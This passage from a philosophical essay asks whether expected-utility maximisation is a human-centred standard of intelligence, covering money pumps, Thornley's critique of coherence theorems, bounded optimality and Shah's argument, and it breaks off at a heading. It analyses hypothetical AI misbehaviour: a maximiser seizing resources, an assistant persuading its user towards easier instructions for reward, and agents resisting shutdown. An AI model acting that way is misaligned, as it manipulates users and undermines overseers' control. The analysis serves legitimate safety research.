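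The charge is strongest if goals stay fixed, and Bostrom lists reasons why they might not. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trade with it. It might change a goal that others object to, or change its goals to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion. It might even delete a part of its utility function that almost never matters, to save storage. Bostrom therefore predicts, with exceptions, that agents will keep their goals, but he doesn't make fixed goals part of what he means by intelligence. The exceptions are awkward for his way of counting agents, though, because it implies that an agent that changed its goals for good reasons would have replaced itself with another.

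Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns an agent's preferences among lotteries and doesn't require the agent to persist over time. Arguments like the money pump do assume a lasting agent, because the trades add up to a loss for an agent only if that agent makes them all. If three copies of an agent with different preferences make one trade each, their owner may end up poorer even though no copy has been inconsistent.

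The axioms also don't specify where one agent ends and the next begins. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program can each choose between two methods. The slow method finishes one task for certain. The fast method finishes two tasks 90% of the time, and otherwise permanently crashes the copy before it finishes any. If utility is the number of tasks that all the copies finish, the fast method has an expected total of 1,800 against 1,000, and every copy should use it. If each copy also cares a great deal about its own survival, each should use the slow one. Both sets of preferences satisfy the axioms. We could describe the first case as one agent with a thousand bodies and the second as a thousand agents, but that distinction comes from the preferences we chose to attribute to the copies. If a program is about to become two programs in two rooms, there is also no agreed probability that it will find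 itself in the room on the left.

The assumption of a single self comes closest to the kind of human feature the critics need. A human has one body and cannot divide, so a theory made for humans could take the agent's boundary for granted. With software, somebody has to decide where one agent ends. But rival definitions need a boundary as well. Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, scores one agent at a time. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a critique of definitions of AGI, notes that most AI tests measure individual models acting alone. It lists Bostrom among the exceptions, since he allows that firms, countries and even humanity as a whole could be intelligent. The assumption of a single self may well come from the human case, but giving up expected utility would not remove it.

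### Greed and domination

Other critics see human traits in the goals attributed to the maximiser. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang discusses a scenario of Elon Musk's in which a strawberry-picking AI keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists find this plausible because they are used to companies that behave the same way. He writes that every startup would like to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors, and that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

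The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, blames our evolution instead. Natural selection is competitive, so human reasoning evolved alongside goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. There is no reason for a machine without that history to share them. He writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he had already accused people who imagine AI dystopias of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

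Bostrom's distinction between a felt drive and an instrumental reason answers most of this charge. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, had used "drives" for tendencies that will be present in a system unless someone counteracts them. The word can be read as Pinker reads it, but the argument doesn't depend on that reading. An agent that values strawberries has a reason to acquire land even if owning land means nothing to it. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and says that the goals are extraneous to intelligence, which is very close to Bostrom's view. This refutes the claim that clever machines will want power because clever apes do, but it leaves open whether power would be useful to them for whatever else they want.

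Pinker has a separate reply to that possibility. People worry that an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town. He calls such stories self-refuting, because intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker meant. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence. A controller whose only goal is the water level has no conflicting goal to balance. It may also understand exactly what the engineers meant without having the goal of doing it. Pinker has a stronger argument when he says that engineers test machines before trusting them with dams, but that argument depends on how engineers behave rather than on what intelligence involves.

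The axioms require neither greed nor restraint. Suppose an agent wants at least 100 baskets of strawberries, and its utility is 1 if it gets them and 0 if it doesn't. Its own field gives it a 99% chance. Seizing a neighbour's field would raise the chance to 99.5%, so it seizes the field, even though it has no use for a 101st basket. If its utility also fell by 0.01 for each field it seized, that loss would exceed the 0.005 gain in expected utility, and the agent would leave the field alone. Chiang says technologists are unable "to conceive of moderation as a virtue". Expected-utility theory can easily represent moderation, but someone has to put it into the utility function, whereas most people learn at least some of it from other people.

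In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander agrees that the maximiser resembles a corporation. He expects companies, evolution and a future AI to have things in common because they are all non-human optimisers. The people at Facebook, for example, know that friends enjoy meeting in person, but the company has little incentive to act on this. Alexander objects to using the resemblance as evidence that the danger from AI is imaginary. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build one. He adds that the worry began with Bostrom in Oxford and with Yudkowsky, and that people in Silicon Valley took it up later.

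Evolution is Alexander's most useful example, because natural selection favoured one result at the expense of everything else long before there were companies, or people to project anything. Still, some of his readers thought he had misread Chiang's essay, which they took to be a warning about capitalism that used AI as an illustration. Chiang's later writing supports their reading. In a 2023 article quoted in Idiolect's *Capitalism is the machine* (2024), he says that AI is dangerous to the extent that it increases the power of capitalism. That claim is about who will own the machines and how the owners will use them, so it could be true whether or not the machines maximise expected utility.

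One part of Chiang's essay does bear on the standard. He observes that the strawberry picker lacks insight, since it never asks whether its course of action is a good idea, as nearly every adult has done. He says a superintelligent AI ought to realise that covering the planet with strawberry fields isn't in its own or anyone else's interests. The claim about its own interests begs the question, because an agent that values only strawberries would be getting what it values. But people do sometimes reconsider the things they want for their own sake, and the expected-utility formula doesn't distinguish doing this well from doing it badly.

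Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make this point more carefully. They describe a widespread "instrumentality thesis" that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, and they find it in Russell, Legg and Hutter, and Bostrom. One could instead count the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence. They warn that researchers who leave this ability out prepare the way for machines that pursue their designers' goals and cannot question those goals. They regard intelligence as a "thick" concept that both describes and evaluates, as health does, so anyone who defines it must decide what is worth valuing. They don't consider this a defect, but they want researchers to state their values openly and give the people whom AI affects a say.

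Their clearest examples of commercial values come from rival definitions. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and his co-author Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Chiang's complaint applies much better to Suleyman's test than to a utility function, which may equally represent a wish to give money away.

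Defenders can grant that the narrow definition reflects a choice. Bostrom says he chose this definition to predict what different kinds of system would do, and a powerful machine with worthless goals could still do a great deal. A definition that gave credit for choosing good goals would need a standard of goodness. Using what people approve of as the standard would make the definition more human-centred, while using a moral truth independent of people would require someone to say what that truth is before testing a machine against it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues may be right that it would be better to build machines able to dissent. That is a reason to want more than instrumental rationality from a machine, but it doesn't make instrumental rationality a peculiarly human trait.

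### Steering as part of intelligence

The remaining complaint is that the definition assumes agency. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accuses them of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence as predicting and steering. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a journey time but can't clear the traffic. If intelligence includes steering, the review argues, then any sufficiently intelligent system is a "world-shaping agent" by definition, and no evidence is needed to show that it is. Including steering in the definition would also be a human-centred mistake if, as Pinker thinks, reasoning and wanting occur together in humans only because of how we evolved.

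In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that prediction and planning are hard to separate in any very good predictor. A physicist must plan experiments, and even someone who only sits and thinks must choose what to think about next and which method to try. A company that tried to build only a superb predictor would therefore end up building something that plans.

Reason correctly answers that a weather model able to run experiments would be more accurate than one that couldn't, but would not control the weather. A system that plans its own research is steering something, but showing that it would steer the world takes a further argument, such as Omohundro's or Bostrom's claim that resources help with almost any goal. However, the review also accepts that systems without agency can't make certain predictions, so a developer who wants those predictions has a reason to add agency.

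The charge that the definition makes the danger true by definition is weaker. Without the word "intelligence", Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is that a machine far better than people at predicting and steering would probably kill everyone. That may be false, but it is not a tautology, and the definition doesn't help to prove it. Stockfish steers chess games very well and poses no danger to people. The review itself supplies another counterexample when it says that markets predict and steer, although nobody controls them, and have brought prosperity. If a market can satisfy the definition, the definition doesn't require a single agent with a plan.

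The review's main example of prediction without steering, the language model, is also out of date. The review says that language models have "no ability to act in the world", and that the parts of an AI agent which set goals and plan are conventional software written by engineers. But the leading models now play the ARC-AGI-3 games well, and in those games the model itself works out the goal and chooses every move. Prediction without steering is still possible, as in Google Maps.

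Pure predictors are a bigger problem for expected-utility maximisation than for Yudkowsky and Soares, who give credit for prediction. The standard applies to choices, so a flawless forecaster that never had to choose anything would be neither rational nor irrational by this standard. It would have all the probabilities but no use for utilities. Many people would call such a forecaster intelligent, so the standard is incomplete as a definition of intelligence. But the omission favours things that choose over things that don't, and animals, companies and chess programs make choices as well as people.

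## Do the axioms bind every capable agent?

Defenders of expected-utility maximisation can argue that its axioms apply to every agent, because any agent that violates them does worse by its own standards, whatever its goals or physical makeup. That would make the axioms independent of human nature. But if violations harm agents only under special conditions, the theory may be human-centred in assuming those conditions.

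### A penny for each trade

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates the argument with pizza. Someone prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose this person has a slice of mushroom pizza and a dollar, and will pay a penny for any swap they prefer:

1. They swap mushroom for pineapple and have 99 cents left.
2. They swap pineapple for onion and have 98 cents left.
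3. They swap onion for mushroom and have 97 cents left.

They now have the slice they started with and three cents less. After 33 rounds they have the same slice and one penny. (Yudkowsky charges only for the first swap, because one lost penny is enough for the argument.) Refusing every offer would have left them with the same pizza and all their money. Decision theorists call accepting the swaps a dominated strategy, meaning another available strategy does better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.

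Yudkowsky argues that the penny can stand for other resources, such as the time it takes to move the slices around, so the argument doesn't depend on a human desire for money. Nobody else gains that time, but a capable agent can usually turn time into something it wants. Bostrom's machine that counts grains of sand has no use for pennies, but it does no counting while it swaps pizza slices.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples also involves no trader. A hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three, and hygiene training for nurses costs $10,000 and saves about a hundred. An administrator who buys the transplant and rejects the other two saves one life with money that could have saved more than a hundred. In general, if no single price per life fits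 the administrator's choices, the same money could have saved more lives, whether or not the administrator ever thought of a price. There are exceptions when an item costs more than the money left in the budget.

These arguments assume an agent that wants something scarce, keeps the same preferences from one choice to the next, and will give something up to satisfy them. An animal looking for food can meet these conditions as well as a shopper can, so they don't limit the arguments to humans.

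The simple pump also assumes that the agent doesn't look ahead. Suppose the pizza eater knows all three offers in advance and knows that refusing one ends the trading. They can see that if they took the onion, they would then trade it for mushroom again. They prefer pineapple to mushroom, so they pay one penny for the pineapple and stop there, having lost nothing by their own standards.

A different series of offers catches even this agent. It now starts with a slice of onion pizza:

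- Offer 1: pay a penny to keep the onion and hear no more offers.
- Offer 2, if it refuses: swap the onion for pineapple, which ends the trading.
- Offer 3, if it refuses again: swap the onion for mushroom.

Suppose an agent has the onion, and prefers mushroom to onion, onion to pineapple, and pineapple to mushroom. It can accept one of three offers, made in turn: pay a penny to keep the onion, swap it for the pineapple, or swap it for the mushroom. At offer 3 it would take the mushroom. Foreseeing this, it would take the pineapple at offer 2, because it prefers pineapple to mushroom. Foreseeing that, it pays the penny at offer 1, because it prefers onion to pineapple. It could have kept both the onion and the penny by refusing all three offers, but then it would have had to refuse the mushroom at offer 3, against its own preference. The case against cyclic preferences is therefore strong,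 and it applies even to an agent that foresees its own choices.

Yudkowsky builds a similar money pump for independence, using an agent with the preferences of the Allais paradox. This agent prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin toss determines whether the agent plays, and a switch determines whether it plays for the certain million (A) or the 90% gamble (B). Before the toss, the agent pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the toss lets it play, it pays another penny to move the switch back, so it has spent two pennies to end up with the option it started with.

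Foresight is more useful here, because an agent that knew it would move the switch back would not pay the first penny. It would keep A while preferring B, and might pay someone to lock the switch at B, but it would not suffer a sure loss. In a note, Yudkowsky describes his demonstrations as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" and leaves the proofs to others.

### The missing pump for continuity

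*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on a 2023 analysis by the philosopher Adam Bales, who rejects both main premises of the argument from these pumps to expected-utility maximisation. The first premise is that an agent that breaks any of the four axioms is open to a series of trades that ends in a sure loss. The second is that advanced AI will not be open to such losses. Together they imply that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms and behave as if it maximised expected utility.

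His objection to the first is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but will not give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. The agent will still prefer A minus a penny to any gamble between A and C. It will therefore pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10% or one in a billion. The agent gets something it wants for its penny, so the loss is not certain, though the payment may look foolish.

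An AI might have preferences like this for a respectable reason. If its designers told it to count suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer, it might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would then pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of that outcome, however small. Bales doubts that a swindler could easily cheat such an AI by offering to prevent infinite suffering for £100, because the AI would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether another use of the money would do more good.

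Preferences that violate continuity can still be described mathematically. An agent can have several utility functions ranked by importance, and consult the second only when the first produces a tie. That agent still maximises something, but no single number represents how much it values each outcome. Bales also suggests keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as people remember that it is one.

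### An egg, an album and a dollar

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) makes a broader objection. For about fifteen years, AI safety researchers had cited certain theorems as proof that any agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Thornley, a philosopher, went through these theorems and found none that proves this.

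The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility. They don't show that an agent who violates the axioms will lose anything. Dutch book arguments do show how an agent can be made to lose money, but they concern its degrees of belief. Someone who thinks a coin toss has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads and 70 cents for one worth a dollar on tails, spending $1.30 to win a dollar. This person needs more consistent beliefs, but the argument places no limits on their preferences.

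Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky takes to be the real argument for expected utility, comes closest to showing that the axioms bind every capable agent. According to the theorem, a policy for choosing actions in response to observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive chance. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent without complete preferences will lose anything. Thornley finds the same gap in Omohundro's attempt to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities.

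The remaining arguments for the axioms are money pumps, which have disputable premises and are not theorems. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend all four axioms, but he assumes completeness in arguing for the other three. If his money pump for completeness fails, those three arguments rest on an unsupported premise.

Completeness rules out what Thornley calls preferential gaps. We can tell a gap from indifference by slightly improving one of the options. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But if someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still can't when the egg comes with a dollar, they have a preferential gap.

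The agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, and has no preference between the album and either of them. It starts with the egg and the dollar. A trader offers the album in exchange for both, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer what it has to the album. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent may accept again. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the egg it started with but without the dollar.

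However, the agent's preferences never force it to accept. Thornley's agent follows the rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A+ for B, it will not take A, so it finishes with either A+ or B. Following this rule doesn't go against the agent's preferences, because it never preferred A to B.

Thornley proves that this holds more generally, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming, and can reason backwards from them. Suppose it gives up X to reach a choice between Y and Z. Since it looked ahead, at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule tells it to take Z. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would have kept X. The proof doesn't cover agents with cyclic preferences,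 because their strict preferences are not transitive.

A drawback of the rule is that the agent must remember what it has turned down. If two copies of a program manage the same egg without sharing records, one can swap A+ for B and the other B for A, and their owner loses the dollar. A maximiser can avoid this without memory. If it trades A+ for B, then B has at least as much utility as A+ and therefore more than A, so it will refuse to trade B for A.

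The agent's choices also depend on its history. Two agents with identical preferences may each hold the album and be offered the egg, but if one has already turned down the egg plus a dollar, only the other is free to accept. An agent that can't foresee its offers may also give up something good and then find only worse things available. Thornley replies that such losses are due to the agent's ignorance, not its preferences.

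A rule that protects an agent from losses can also make it miss gains. John Wentworth, an AI researcher, suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for things it strictly prefers. Suppose such an agent has no strict preference between A and B, and could swap A for B and then B for A+, which is A plus a dollar. Thornley points out that it would refuse the first swap and never get the dollar. Thornley's own rule, taken literally, doesn't prevent this either, because an agent that keeps A at the start has not yet turned anything down. To be sure of getting the dollar, the agent must compare whole plans before it begins.

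### Does the past count?

Gustafsson argues in reply that the rule is irrational. In his view, whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open to the agent. Once the agent has the album, A+ is no longer available, so it can't make taking A irrational. Since taking both swaps is irrational but the second swap is not, he concludes that the first must be. He uses this argument to build a stronger pump, in which an agent with these preferences must take a loss if it follows his principles of rationality.

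Thornley answers that Gustafsson's principle concerns what rationality requires, whereas AI researchers want to predict what machines will do. To support such predictions, the principle would have to become the claim that advanced machines will ignore options they can no longer reach. Thornley sees no reason to expect this, because a machine with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by taking those options into account. The principle is hardly a human trait, since people often let past refusals influence them, but it is an extra assumption, and an agent could be capable without following it.

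Yudkowsky replied to Thornley's essay that he could supply the missing step by swapping two goods between which the agent has no preference, in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump. The agent would have no reason to object. Thornley answered that Yudkowsky had confused acyclic preferences with transitive ones, and that an agent following the rule would object to the swap that completed the pump. Yudkowsky then asked for an example of what such an agent would do, and compared the argument to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock can be represented as indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete. Unlike a rock, the agent with the egg and the album wants things, and it can be arbitrarily powerful.

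An agent's preferences can have no cycles and still not be transitive. For example, it can prefer A to B and B to C but have no preference between A and C. A reader proposed a money pump for this case, in which the agent chooses C over A, pays a penny to swap C for B, and pays another to swap B for A, which it could have had for nothing. Thornley replied that an agent that looked ahead would see that choosing C meant ending up with A and two pennies less, so it would choose A at the start.

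Another critic, in the comments on Thornley's essay, offered a theorem that does involve losses. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If nobody can take money from the agent by leading it through a loop of such moves, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it shows only that there are no cycles. The critic agreed that using such a function assumes completeness, since it gives a price for every pair of worlds. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake by leaving this assumption unstated.

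One reader of the essay also complained that Thornley had attacked an extreme position. The reader wrote that a very powerful AI could obviously break an axiom in some way that never mattered, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley answered that none of the theorems implies even the weaker claim that every non-maximiser would follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation. Another reader thought that an agent with one gap in its preferences would differ only slightly from a maximiser. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that an agent could have many gaps and might then behave very differently.

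Thornley's case against the theorems holds up, since his critics mostly conceded that the theorems need completeness. He shows that capable machines could have gaps in their preferences and still not be exploited, which is enough to refute the claim that the axioms bind every capable agent. He doesn't show that capable machines will have such gaps.

### Should a machine be able to rank everything?

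Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that completeness is a poor norm for both people and machines. They report that many decision theorists no longer regard it as a requirement of rationality. On this view, an agent need only have preferences that it could extend to a complete and consistent ranking. The person with the egg and the album meets this requirement, since they could settle on either one as the better. Someone with cyclic preferences doesn't, because adding preferences to a cycle doesn't remove it.

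One of their reasons for building machines with incomplete preferences is to keep the machines faithful to the people they serve. Someone deciding between two careers may not yet have a preference. An AI that ranks every outcome must treat one career as better or the two as exactly equal, and if it treats one as better, it may steer the person towards it before they have made up their mind. This argument appeals to human values, but it also counts against the idea that completeness is a human trait. A complete ranking fits the economists' ideal consumer more than real people, who often leave things unranked.

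The other reason is safety. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people want a tool to do its job in one setting without trying to influence others. They consider an assistant that earns a reward for carrying out whatever instruction it has been given. If it adds up its rewards over time, its utility is

$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, c_t)$$

where *s* is the state of the world at time *t* and *c* is the instruction then in force. Suppose an easy instruction earns 10 a day and a hard one earns 4. The assistant has a reason to persuade its user to give it the easy instruction, since that gains it 6 a day. Its designers wanted it to care only about the current task, but the sum compares every task with every other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest preferences that are complete within each task and leave outcomes of different tasks unranked. The assistant could then do either job well without preferring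 one to the other.

This also partly answers the challenge to name a useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley wants to use gaps in preferences for a related purpose, to build an agent that doesn't resist being shut down. These proposals describe possible designs and aren't evidence of what engineers will build. If training tends to close such gaps, designers will have to work to keep them open.

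### Would a machine repair itself?

Even if violating any axiom exposed an agent to a loss, the agent might have good reasons to keep its preferences. Bales objects to the second premise, arguing that avoiding every possible money pump has small benefits and large drawbacks.

The benefits are small because a pump does no harm unless the agent meets the right series of offers. A trader who wants to pump an agent must know its preferences and have the goods it wants, and there is usually an easier way to exploit it. Fraudsters lie, employers use economic power, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. An agent that satisfies all four axioms is just as open to these methods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite research showing that competitive markets can protect agents that don't maximise expected utility, and that evolution doesn't always eliminate such agents.

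Successful institutions show that exploitable preferences can be tolerable. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the same cycle as the three merged programs that voted on X, Y and Z. In a democracy, each new government may undo what the last one paid for. Yet these companies and democracies survive in competition with other firms and states. Either they rarely face a money pump, or voting has advantages that outweigh the losses.

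Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. One explanation is that an agent that notices more about the world has more detailed preferences, and so more chances to be inconsistent. If that is right, more intelligence may make the axioms harder to satisfy. The evidence counts against the expectation that intelligence brings consistency, and also against some critics' view that the axioms describe human beings.

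Working on consistency leaves an agent less effort for other things, such as learning to spot fraud. Consistency may also have a drawback for a machine that designs its own successor. Suppose the machine prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and gives its successor a consistent ranking with A above C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, even though the first machine prefers C.

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the case study of Omohundro's prediction with two colleagues, raises a similar worry. A maximiser sacrifices anything missing from its utility function for the smallest gain in anything included. A machine that didn't fully understand its own values might leave something out when it wrote them down and lose it for good, so it could reasonably decide that becoming a maximiser was too dangerous. It might also belong to a group whose members had agreed not to become ruthlessly consistent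 so that they could keep trusting one another.

Armstrong adds that people buy extended warranties and fall for marketing tricks, but don't usually lose money to the same obvious trick repeatedly. A machine that lost only small amounts would be under little pressure to change. A maximiser would try to avoid even these losses, but a machine that isn't yet a maximiser might not. Omohundro's argument therefore depends partly on the machine already trying to avoid waste as a maximiser would.

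Armstrong also offers human beings as a counterexample, since many people don't try to become more rational and some give up mental sharpness for pleasure. A reader objected that giving up sharpness for pleasure is consistent with maximising. If rationality is only a means, an agent may trade it for an end, just as people spend money on trips to Tahiti. The objection is fair, but it covers only one of Armstrong's examples. Armstrong accepts that an AI *could* develop as Omohundro describes, and doubts only that this is very likely. He still thinks the maximiser is a useful simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics.

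Other writers had already made a weaker claim. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends a pressure towards such behaviour rather than a guarantee of it. Bales reaches a similar position. He expects the development of advanced AI to push it towards behaving like a maximiser, mainly in situations that it often meets and where somebody could actually exploit it. How far it moves in that direction will depend on the other pressures on it. He recommends using expected utility alongside other models, such as game theory, and studying what goals a machine is likely to have.

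The defenders' remaining prediction makes few assumptions about human beings, because scarcity and competition affect bacteria too. But the pressure to maximise expected utility is strongest under market conditions, where agents trade often with clever strangers. A machine that works alone, or with partners it can trust, has less reason to become a maximiser.

### The best program for a machine

Even a machine designed to satisfy the axioms might be unable to, because its time and memory are limited. The economist Herbert Simon argued that similar limits bound people's rationality, and that people often satisfice, which means they stop looking once they find an option that is good enough.

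Suppose an agent has 40 yes-or-no decisions to make. If the value of each is independent of the others, it can settle them one at a time. If each can affect the value of the rest, there are 2<sup>40</sup> combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, and there may be no quick way to find the best one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Camara about which utility functions allow an agent to calculate what to choose in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Some simple classes of utility function allow this, but a large class of others don't. With one of those, an agent limited to polynomial time can either approximate its utility function and break the axioms, or obey the axioms and make choices that aren't even approximately the best by its original utility function.

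On the second option, an agent with limited computing power may waste more of what it values by obeying the axioms than by violating them. This reverses the money-pump argument for obeying the axioms to avoid such waste.

The as-if reading doesn't avoid this problem. An agent that always behaves as if it had found the best combination must have some process that finds it, whatever form the calculation takes. The agent can make its task easier by describing the world in less detail, but it may then miss distinctions that matter to it.

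Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. He argues that a machine much more capable than people may still look consistent to them, because they won't be able to spot the circular choices it can't avoid. This version of the prediction judges consistency by what human observers can detect, though it could be restated for observers of any kind. It also faces Thornley's objection that an agent following the rule about refused options never makes circular choices that anyone could exploit, yet isn't a maximiser with a fixed ranking of eggs and albums.

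Russell's bounded optimality applies maximisation to the choice of program instead of to each decision. For a machine *M*, the best program is

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_M} EU(p)$$

where the set contains every program that *M* can run, and *EU*(*p*) is the expected utility of letting the program *p* make the machine's decisions. This definition counts the time that a program spends thinking, so the best program may be one that uses rules of thumb and is sometimes inconsistent.

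Suppose a machine faces one decision a second for 100 seconds. An exact method takes ten seconds per decision and earns 1 each time. A quick method takes one second and earns 0.8 on average, after losses from its inconsistent preferences. The exact method handles only 10 decisions and earns 10, while the quick method handles all 100 and earns 80. On a machine a hundred times faster, the exact method also handles all 100 and earns 100, so the quick method's inconsistent preferences are no longer worth having.

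Bounded optimality therefore makes the standard depend on the kind of machine, and the human brain is only one kind. A person who satisfices may be running a good program for a brain, and a computer with different limits may need a different program. But the axioms then apply to the ranking of programs and no longer bind every capable agent's choices. The utility function used for that ranking may be the engineer's rather than the machine's.

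## Does calling something a maximiser say anything about it?

The question of whether capable agents tend to become maximisers is interesting only if something could fail to be one. In 2008, commenters on Yudkowsky's *My Naturalistic Awakening* argued about whether anything could. One, Roko, described a universe with only two states, A and B, and a program that alternates between them forever. Roko wrote that a program that produced A and stopped would be a maximiser, with a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B, but that the alternating program would not be, because it keeps leaving whichever state is supposed to be better.

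A reader who signed as Shane answered with a utility function that gives 1 to an alternating series of states and 0 to everything else, so the program gets a perfect score. Roko replied that the example concerned functions that assign a number to each state of the universe. Shane's function assigns numbers to histories, which are whole sequences of states, and Roko accepted that every agent is trivially a maximiser if such functions are allowed.

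Roko's example has a gap even if we assign utilities only to single states. If A and B have the same utility, the alternating program never moves to a worse state, so it still maximises utility. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) mentions a well-known result in inverse reinforcement learning (the study of how to infer goals from behaviour) that a reward function of zero everywhere is consistent with anything an agent does. To deny that the alternating program is a maximiser, we have to rule out both utilities over histories and complete indifference.

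### A utility function for any behaviour

Shane's method works for every agent. An agent's policy, π, is the rule that fixes what it does after each possible series of actions and observations. For any policy without an element of chance, we can define a utility function over histories *h*:

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

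An agent that follows π is certain to get a utility of 1, and no other policy can get more, so π maximises expected utility. This holds whatever probabilities the agent assigns to events, which is odd for a theory of choice under uncertainty.

The function has to give 0 to any history that departs from the policy even once. Suppose it instead gave one point for each step that matched the policy, and the policy led a robot off a cliff at the third step. The robot would earn three points by following the policy, but it could earn more by turning away once and then matching the policy for ten steps, so the policy would no longer be the best one.

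If a policy involves chance, the construction fits it only loosely. If a robot turns left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time, we can give both turns a utility of 1. The robot then maximises utility, but so would a robot that turned left half the time, so we can't use the utility function to explain why the first robot turns left more often.

The same method can make the Allais choices consistent. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is a separate, worse outcome, with a utility of −2, while winning nothing in the second pair has a utility of 0. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has 1.2, the certain million has an expected utility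 of 1 and the first gamble has 0.89 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.99. In the second pair, the safer option has 0.11 and the riskier one 0.12, so both popular choices maximise expected utility.

This description may be accurate for someone who would feel that disappointment. But if we can always divide outcomes more finely, no choice violates the axioms. Pineapple pizza when the alternative is mushroom then counts as a different outcome from pineapple pizza when the alternative is onion, so the pizza eater's preferences never form a cycle.

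### Shah's argument and the reply from training

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the construction to criticise the argument that a very capable AI system will avoid sure losses, therefore maximise expected utility, and therefore pursue goals in ways that may threaten people. Shah objected to the last step. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his objection to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

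Grace, who disagrees with Shah's conclusion, describes goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A robot whose motors follow a list of random numbers doesn't do this, although some utility function ranks its exact sequence of movements highest. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* acknowledges that any observed history is consistent with coherence, because the agent could value that history above all others.

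Defenders reply that real machines don't get their preferences from such constructions. Developers often train a machine by trial and error and grade the results. If the machine pays to go round the pizza cycle, it has less left for whatever earns a good grade, so training weakens the habit. A machine could in principle value circular trades above everything else, but this kind of training would tend to remove that preference. Natural selection has a similar effect on animals, because those that waste energy running in circles leave fewer offspring.

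This is a good reason to expect capable systems to be goal-directed, and it is compatible with Shah's argument. However, it depends on how systems are trained, which the axioms don't cover. Suppose developers graded a dancing robot only on whether it performed each step exactly as choreographed. Successful training would then produce a machine much like the one in the construction, which follows a fixed series of actions for its own sake. The reply from training therefore supports a prediction about systems trained to bring about results, but it doesn't narrow the definition.

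### Who chooses the restriction?

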